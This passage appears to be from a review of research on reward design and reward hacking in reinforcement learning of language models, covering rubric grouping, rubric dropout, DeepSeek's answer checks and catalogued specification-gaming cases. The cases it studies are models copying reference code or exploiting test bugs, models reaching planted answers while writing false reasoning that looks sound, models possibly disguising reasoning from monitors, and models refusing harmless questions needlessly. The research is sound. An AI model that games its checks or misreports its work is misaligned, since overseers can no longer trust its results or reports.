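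Grouping criteria changes the incentive. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the policy meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The first two might be reminders about fluids and rest, and the third a correct decision about urgent care. If the reward is a weighted sum, its expected value is the average of the three probabilities, 0.67. If all three criteria must be met, it is their product, 0.16. The table shows how much the expected reward rises if training raises one probability by 0.1.

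| Criterion | Probability now | Gain under a sum | Gain if all must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Rest | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Urgent care | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.081 |

When the reward is the sum of the three criteria, improving any of them by the same amount increases the reward equally, so a policy does best by making whichever improvement is easiest. When all three criteria must hold, improving one increases the reward in proportion to the product of the other two probabilities. That product is 0.81 for the difficult criterion and 0.18 for each easy one, so the same improvement increases the reward 4.5 times as much when made on the difficult criterion.

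The same formula shows that large groups give a weak policy little to learn from. If the policy met each of the three criteria with a probability of only 0.2, raising one of those probabilities by 0.1 would add just 0.004 to the reward, compared with 0.033 under a sum. When the full method put all the criteria into one group, instead of its usual two to five, about two thirds of the sets of answers compared during training had the same reward for every answer.

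Before training, the experimenters checked the incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points and the grouped reward by 0.8, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed them. Grouping thus removed the reward for empty mentions, but it didn't increase the value of the key advice in answers that already failed the rest of the group's criteria.

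*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that showing the judge the whole checklist and asking for one overall score worked about as well as requiring all the criteria, as did giving partial credit for each group. The paper therefore doesn't conclude that requiring all the criteria is the best rule. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points separately.

The results also varied by subject. In a comparison on 200 prompts per subject, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method. The science criteria require real derivations, so the policy couldn't satisfy them by naming things, but it still earned reward for adding correct material nobody had asked for.

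Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal to what rubrics leave out. The two explanations are compatible. The combination rule matters, since changing it alone made a large difference, but about two thirds of the medical loss remained, and omissions could explain much of that. Failure clauses also fill gaps in a rubric, because they penalize behaviour that no criterion mentions. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, though this is within the variation between training runs.

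Other researchers combine criteria according to their importance or the logical relations between them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion. If urgent care were essential in the fever example, an answer that omitted it would earn nothing, even with good advice on clothing. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead uses a graph of how the criteria depend on one another. A designer could use such a graph to withhold credit for explaining a drug's side effects when the answer recommends the wrong drug.

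Grouping also makes the judge's task harder, because in the full method the judge gives one verdict on a description with several requirements. Criteria with several parts were the largest source of wrong credits in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, so a lenient judge could undo much of grouping's benefit.

### Random subsets and extracted rules

A policy can also exploit a rubric because the rubric stays the same throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with learned reward models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge mark its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score rose to 31.2% by about step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising,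 to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak by step 600.

Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are marked on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable. If "well organized" counts only half the time, a policy benefits less reliably from opening every answer with a tidy list. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

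| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so the method mainly slowed the later decline rather than preventing it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when the reward ignored half the criteria. The difference persisted when Yang, Guo and colleagues trained for two passes over the data, although they had only one run of each kind.

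This isn't evidence that a permanently shorter rubric would be safer. The policy is scored on fewer criteria at each step, but every criterion is used at some point, and the average incentive is roughly that of the full rubric. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse score than ignoring none. The experimenters attribute this to gaps in the remaining criteria, which no longer covered every aspect of quality.

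Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only a quarter of the time. Leaving out similar criteria together removed the incentive more often and improved the results at every model size. A rubric can therefore reward fewer different things than its length suggests.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried a published method that keeps every criterion but gives more weight to those on which the policy's answers differ most. In medicine, the stronger judge's score averaged 27.0, lower than with the ordinary rubric. They suggest that the method may concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

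In another experiment, adding readable rules to a learned reward model delayed the decline. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had a language model explain why people or other models had preferred one answer to another, extract rules from the explanations, and merge the duplicates. A judge then checked whether each answer satisfied each rule, and the reward was the learned model's score plus a scaled version of the fraction of rules satisfied.

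They trained policies for two passes over the data and compared their answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. At first, policies trained with and without the rules won about equally often. After step 52, the win rate fell for the ordinary learned reward and for a version with a length penalty, but held steady with the rules. It also held steady for a version with settings tuned to control length. On a different benchmark, the policy trained with the rules finished about 5 percentage points ahead of all the others. These tests used only 128 examples, so each win rate has a standard error of around 4 points.

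The reward with added rules has more terms and was apparently less exploitable, but much of its advantage may come from one instruction, which told the judge to count a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise. When Wang and Xiong removed this condition, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 fell from 21.6% to 16.5% or lower, compared with 15.1% to 16.8% for policies trained without any rules. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that brevity suffered most in the rubrics they studied.

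### Longer and shorter rubrics

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, trained four versions of a model with 8 billion parameters, using rubrics with different numbers of criteria. A language model generated the rubrics. The table shows average scores on research tasks that involve searching for information and on difficult exam questions.

| Criteria per rubric | Research tasks | Exam questions |
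|---|---|---|
| 5–8 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

The longest rubrics did best on research tasks and the shortest on exam questions, so a longer rubric isn't generally better or worse to train on. Mei and colleagues describe the improvement on research tasks as monotonic, but the score dropped 3.3 points between the first row and the second before rising again. The experiment measured benchmark performance rather than hacking, so it can't show which rubrics were easier to exploit.

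Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. Rubrics written by GPT-5 had an average of 24 criteria of about 5 words each, while the benchmarks' own rubrics had 9 criteria of about 27 words. Models trained on the two kinds scored within a point of each other on five of the six benchmarks. Because GPT-5's criteria were shorter, the two kinds of rubric differed less in total length than in number of criteria.

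*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives a statistical argument for using many criteria. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel. With 25 equally weighted criteria, the random error in the reward is a fifth as large as with one. But the judges in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues kept making the same few kinds of mistake, so a policy that learns to exploit one kind may gain on many criteria at once.

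Splitting criteria into smaller ones has a similar trade-off. It helps a judge that overlooks parts of a long requirement, but Mehta and colleagues argue that splitting too finely rewards answers that are confidently wrong. For example, a designer might replace "recommends 500 milligrams twice a day" with one criterion for giving a dose and another for giving a schedule. An answer that recommends 5,000 milligrams twice a day, ten times the correct dose, would satisfy both. Mehta and colleagues advise using the smallest meaningful unit and testing each criterion. To do this, a designer edits an answer so that the correct verdict changes, then checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

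The number of criteria is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a rubric is. Adding a check on Paris's location closed a loophole, but adding criteria for clothing and rest to the fever rubric let an answer without the urgent advice win. Before adding a criterion, a designer needs to know whether it would catch a bad answer that the current rubric rewards, and whether a policy could use the extra points to make up for missing something more important.

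## Reports from large training runs and collected cases

When a question has a definite answer, developers can often use a verifiable reward, which replaces a rubric's judge with a program that checks the answer. Their experience with such rewards in large training runs is the main practical argument for keeping rewards simple. But other reports describe policies that exploited verifiable rewards or neglected whatever the rewards didn't check.

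### Checking only the answer

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two such checks. For some maths problems, the model has to put its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek used rules like these wherever it could, because it considered them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For creative writing, which has no correct answer, it used a learned reward model.

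The company used the same checks for its first reasoning models, presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and in the journal version by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). One of the models, R1-Zero, trained only on mathematics, coding and logic. Its reward had two equally weighted terms, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the first term as 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. During training, the model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

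Rewarding correct answers suits competition problems because a correct answer is nearly everything the designer wants and is hard to reach by guessing. Guo and colleagues decided against neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training. They also wanted to avoid the extra computation and complexity of retraining a reward model.

DeepSeek's argument therefore favours rules over learned networks, and it fits the experiments in which learned reward models' scores kept rising after quality had begun to fall. It doesn't show that a rule with few terms is safer than one with many, because a suite of a thousand software tests and a comparison with one number are both rules.

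### What the answer check left out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering general questions. Its reward did not measure readability, language consistency, or skill at these tasks, so training did not optimize for them.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward term equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. The model could also raise the term by adding filler in the intended language instead of translating anything, although DeepSeek doesn't report that it did this. For example, if 900 of 1,000 words are in English, the intended language, the term is 0.90. Adding 1,000 words of English filler raises it to 0.95.

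The final stage of training also included general requests. Learned reward models scored answers to these requests for helpfulness or safety, while rules continued to score the reasoning tasks. To stop the helpfulness model from favouring long answers, DeepSeek kept the better and worse answers in that model's training data similar in length. DeepSeek also used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because Guo and colleagues found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

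During this stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Its score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its accuracy on the mathematics competition barely changed. The Arena-Hard gain may overstate the benefit of the learned reward, because DeepSeek had used that benchmark's prompt format to generate the reward model's training data. DeepSeek is best known for a two-term reward, but it used one with more terms when it wanted a more generally useful model. To protect that reward from exploitation, it limited how long the policy could optimize the learned part.

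### Copied code and added checks

Policies can also exploit a reward that a program computes. In *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a language model learned to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task supplied a working reference program written with PyTorch, a standard software library. The model had to write a kernel that gave the same results, preferably faster. An incorrect kernel earned nothing, and a correct one earned

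0.3 + (running time of the reference program / running time of the kernel).

This formula is short and readable, but it has a loophole. A model that returns the reference program gets the right results at the original speed and earns 1.3, while a correct kernel that the model writes itself earns 0.8 if it runs at half that speed. A model that can't yet write fast kernels therefore earns more by copying the reference.

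In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters frequently did this. Sometimes it copied the reference code outright. At other times it wrote a faulty kernel with an instruction to run the reference code if the kernel failed, or defined its program as an extension of the reference program and added nothing. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any answer containing certain PyTorch functions or the keywords "try", "except" or "pass".

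The usual method of comparing each answer's reward with its group's average made the problem worse. Baronio and colleagues used groups of 16 answers and divided each answer's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers receive the same positive reward and the rest receive nothing, each successful answer scores 1. If only one answer is rewarded, it scores 3.9. When a task is too hard for the model, a cheating answer may be the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly. Baronio and colleagues therefore also switched to a more capable model with 32 billion parameters.

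The larger model found a subtler exploit. Some tasks combined a compute-heavy operation with several light ones, and the model rewrote the light ones but left the heavy one in PyTorch. A stricter check on PyTorch functions stopped this. The test program also had a bug that let a kernel reuse memory where the reference program had just stored the correct results, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the kernel before the reference program.

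With the checks in place, training raised the share of tasks the model could solve from 56% to 82%, given 16 series of attempts at each task. The average speed of its best solutions, counting failures as zero, rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of the reference program. Baronio and colleagues don't report how often the model cheated before and after each change, so the effect of each check is unknown.

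Their other additions to the reward worked less well. When they gave credit for code that just compiled or ran, the model produced code that did so but gave wrong results. When they raised the bonus for correctness from 0.3 to 1, the model concentrated on correctness and searched less for faster solutions. The checks that helped could only reduce the reward, whereas these additions gave the model new ways to earn it. The checks also have drawbacks, since a ban on the word "try" rejects legitimate code that uses it.

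### Rewarding a refusal without reading the answer

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards of increasing complexity. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images. The models were supposed to answer the harmless questions and refuse the risky ones.

The simplest reward identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot". On a risky question, it gave 3 for a refusal and −3 for anything else. On a harmless question, it gave −1.5 for a refusal and 1.5 for anything else. The second reward gave less weight to whether the response was a refusal and added points for using the same words as a reference answer. The third also added points for naming things in the image and subtracted points for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents.

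A much larger model then judged whether each answer was reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged to be hacking on clearly harmless or clearly risky questions.

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or not | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus words from a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
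| Plus words for things in the image | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The simplest reward did worst at every size. Even with 32 billion parameters, the larger model scored 54.9% of the answers under this reward below those given before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% under the second reward.

Yao and colleagues call their simplest reward "outcome-only", but unlike DeepSeek's answer check, it doesn't test whether the answer is right. They also deliberately tilted it towards refusal. Under its formula, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the model's estimated chance that a question is risky is above one in three.

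Another problem is how all three rewards score length: they subtract 0.01 per word and add 0.1 for answers longer than five words. Under the simplest reward, six meaningless words in reply to a harmless question earn 1.54, while a helpful answer of 150 words earns 0.10. Under the second reward, the six words earn 0.54 if none of them are in the reference answer, and the helpful answer earns 1.22 if it contains half of the reference answer's words. Comparing answers with a reference thus corrected a severe fault in the simplest reward, but a plain check for correct answers would also have avoided it.

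The third reward had the most terms but did slightly worse than the second at every size. Yao and colleagues explain that a model can earn the extra points by mentioning objects without using the image to answer the question. The differences are only 2 to 3 points, and with 320 test questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points. The consistent direction across sizes is therefore stronger evidence than any single comparison.

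For chart questions, Yao and colleagues instead had a large model judge whether each answer was grounded in the image. Adding this judgment to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra evidence helps only if the check on it is reliable. That is plausible, but the two comparisons used different tasks as well as different checks, and the drop on chart questions is small.

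In another experiment, Yao and colleagues used a deliberately absurd reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and much less for anything else. With 8-billion-parameter models, the hacking rate was 45.5% under one training algorithm and around 67% under another. The reward was the same both times, so its length could not explain the difference.

### Right answers with unsound reasoning

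Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted loopholes in maths and coding tasks to study how models exploit an answer check that ignores their reasoning. In some maths problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number. In one version of the coding tasks, the checker accepted any program containing the word "else".

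The models learned to use these loopholes while writing reasoning that looked normal. One problem asked how many ways seven books can be arranged under certain rules, and the planted answer was 48. The model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48, although the product is 96. Another model calculated 115,200 and then put a minus sign in front of it to satisfy the faulty checker.

To detect such cases, Wang and colleagues cut the written reasoning short at various points and made the model answer immediately. An honest model usually needs most of its reasoning to reach the right answer, while a model that copies the planted answer can give it almost at once. In one maths experiment, the test scored close to 1 at detecting hacking, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. A larger language model that read the full reasoning scored about 0.7. On coding tasks, the test scored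 about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

Because the loopholes were artificial, these results don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary training. But Wang and colleagues mention two real incidents. An AI system for writing GPU code appeared to make a program 100 times faster, but it had bypassed the check for correct results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 looked up the solution in later versions of the software it was supposed to repair.

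A designer could add a reward term for sound reasoning, but a monitor would have to judge the reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that models under optimization pressure may learn to disguise their reasoning to get past such a monitor. The designer can also remove the planted answer or repair the checker without adding a term to the reward.

### A dozen collected cases

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in a 2016 blog post. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But players also score points by hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent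 scored 20% more than human players on average.

Both sides of the debate can use this case. *AI Finds A Way* presents it as an example of what happens when an agent trains on "a simple reward function", and a critic of short rewards would add a term for finishing. If a human player scores 100 and the circling boat 120, a bonus of more than 20 for finishing would make racing like a human score higher than circling. A supporter of short rewards would instead delete the points for targets and reward only winning. That would remove the reason to circle, but the boat might rarely win by chance and so have little to learn from.

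Victoria Krakovna, who also worked on *AI Finds A Way*, keeps a list of such cases with colleagues, who call them specification gaming. The table sorts twelve cases from their list by main cause. "Added term" means a reward for something that was supposed to lead to the goal, like the reward that led a simulated bicycle to ride in circles. "Missing term or rule" means that nothing in the reward or the set-up ruled out the unwanted behaviour.

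| Task | What the system did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Circled to hit the same targets | Added term |
| NetHack, a dungeon game, with points for progress | Stayed on the early levels and killed monsters | Added term |
| StarCraft II battles, with points for damage | Let enemy shields recover so that it could damage them again | Added term |
| Pokémon Red, with points for unfamiliar images | Stayed near moving water and flowers | Added term |
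| Grasping objects, judged by people watching from one angle | Held the claw between the camera and the object | Faulty measurement |
| Designing tasks that one robot controller can do and another can't yet | Made tasks easy for the first and too hard for the second | Faulty measurement |
| Turning aerial photos into maps and back | Hid details of the photo in the map | Faulty measurement |
| Hide-and-seek | Pushed ramps through walls and rode on boxes | Simulator bug |
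| Doom, inside a neural network's imitation of the game | Moved in ways that stopped fireballs from forming | Simulator bug |
| StarCraft II battles, without points for damage | Left the area so that the game's own program took over the fighting | Simulator bug |
| Hide-and-seek in an endless space | Ran away forever, holding a wall as cover | Missing term or rule |
| Walking, with no minimum height for the body | Slid along on its hips | Missing term or rule |

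The tally is four added terms, three faulty measurements, three simulator bugs and two missing terms or rules. This seems to favour short rewards, but depends on some debatable choices. The boat race and NetHack would count as missing terms if we attributed them to the lack of a large enough reward for the real goal, making the tally two added terms and four missing ones. The Pokémon case could count as a faulty measurement, because its designer fixed it by requiring a bigger difference before an image counted as new. The endless game of hide-and-seek could count as a simulator bug, because the researchers built walls as well as adding a penalty for leaving the area.

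The two StarCraft cases come closest to a comparison within one environment. Rewarding damage encouraged the agents to keep their enemies alive so they could farm their shields. The shorter reward, which left out damage, removed that incentive, but the agents still found a way to win without fighting. The researchers fixed this second exploit by changing how the game handled its boundaries.

In NetHack, as in the DoorKey puzzle, the simplest reward gives agents almost nothing to learn from. A program could easily check whether the player has fetched an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returned to the surface, but agents succeed so rarely that researchers use the game's score instead.

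### Why the cases can't be turned into rates

Collections of failures leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 1,000 training runs with short rewards produce 10 cases of hacking, and 100 runs with long rewards produce 5. A list of these cases would contain twice as many from short rewards, although hacking was five times as frequent in runs with long ones. *AI Finds A Way* has 26 anecdotes, chosen because the behaviour was surprising and instructive, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each.

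The researchers and companies that train these systems also decide what to publish, and they may not mention a model that has become slightly too wordy because it is less memorable than a burning boat. The plausible reasoning in the experiments by Wang and colleagues suggests that some hacks are never noticed. Failures may also be reported more often when the reward is readable, because people can more easily work out what went wrong.

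Developers tend to use simple rewards on tasks that are easy to check. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for mathematics and mostly learned reward models for general requests. If its models hacked the reward less in mathematics, the difference could be due to the task as much as to the type of reward.
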